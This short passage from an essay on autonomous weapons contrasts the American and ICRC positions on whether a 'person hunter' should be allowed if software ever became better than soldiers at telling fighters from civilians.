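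The disagreement about the person hunter makes little practical difference today, since no published test suggests that software can reliably distinguish a fighter from a farmer or recognise a surrender. It would matter if software became better than soldiers at these judgments. The American position would then allow the weapon, on the grounds that a ban would lead to more civilian deaths. The ICRC would still want it banned, because it believes that people should never hand life-and-death decisions to machines, however accurate.
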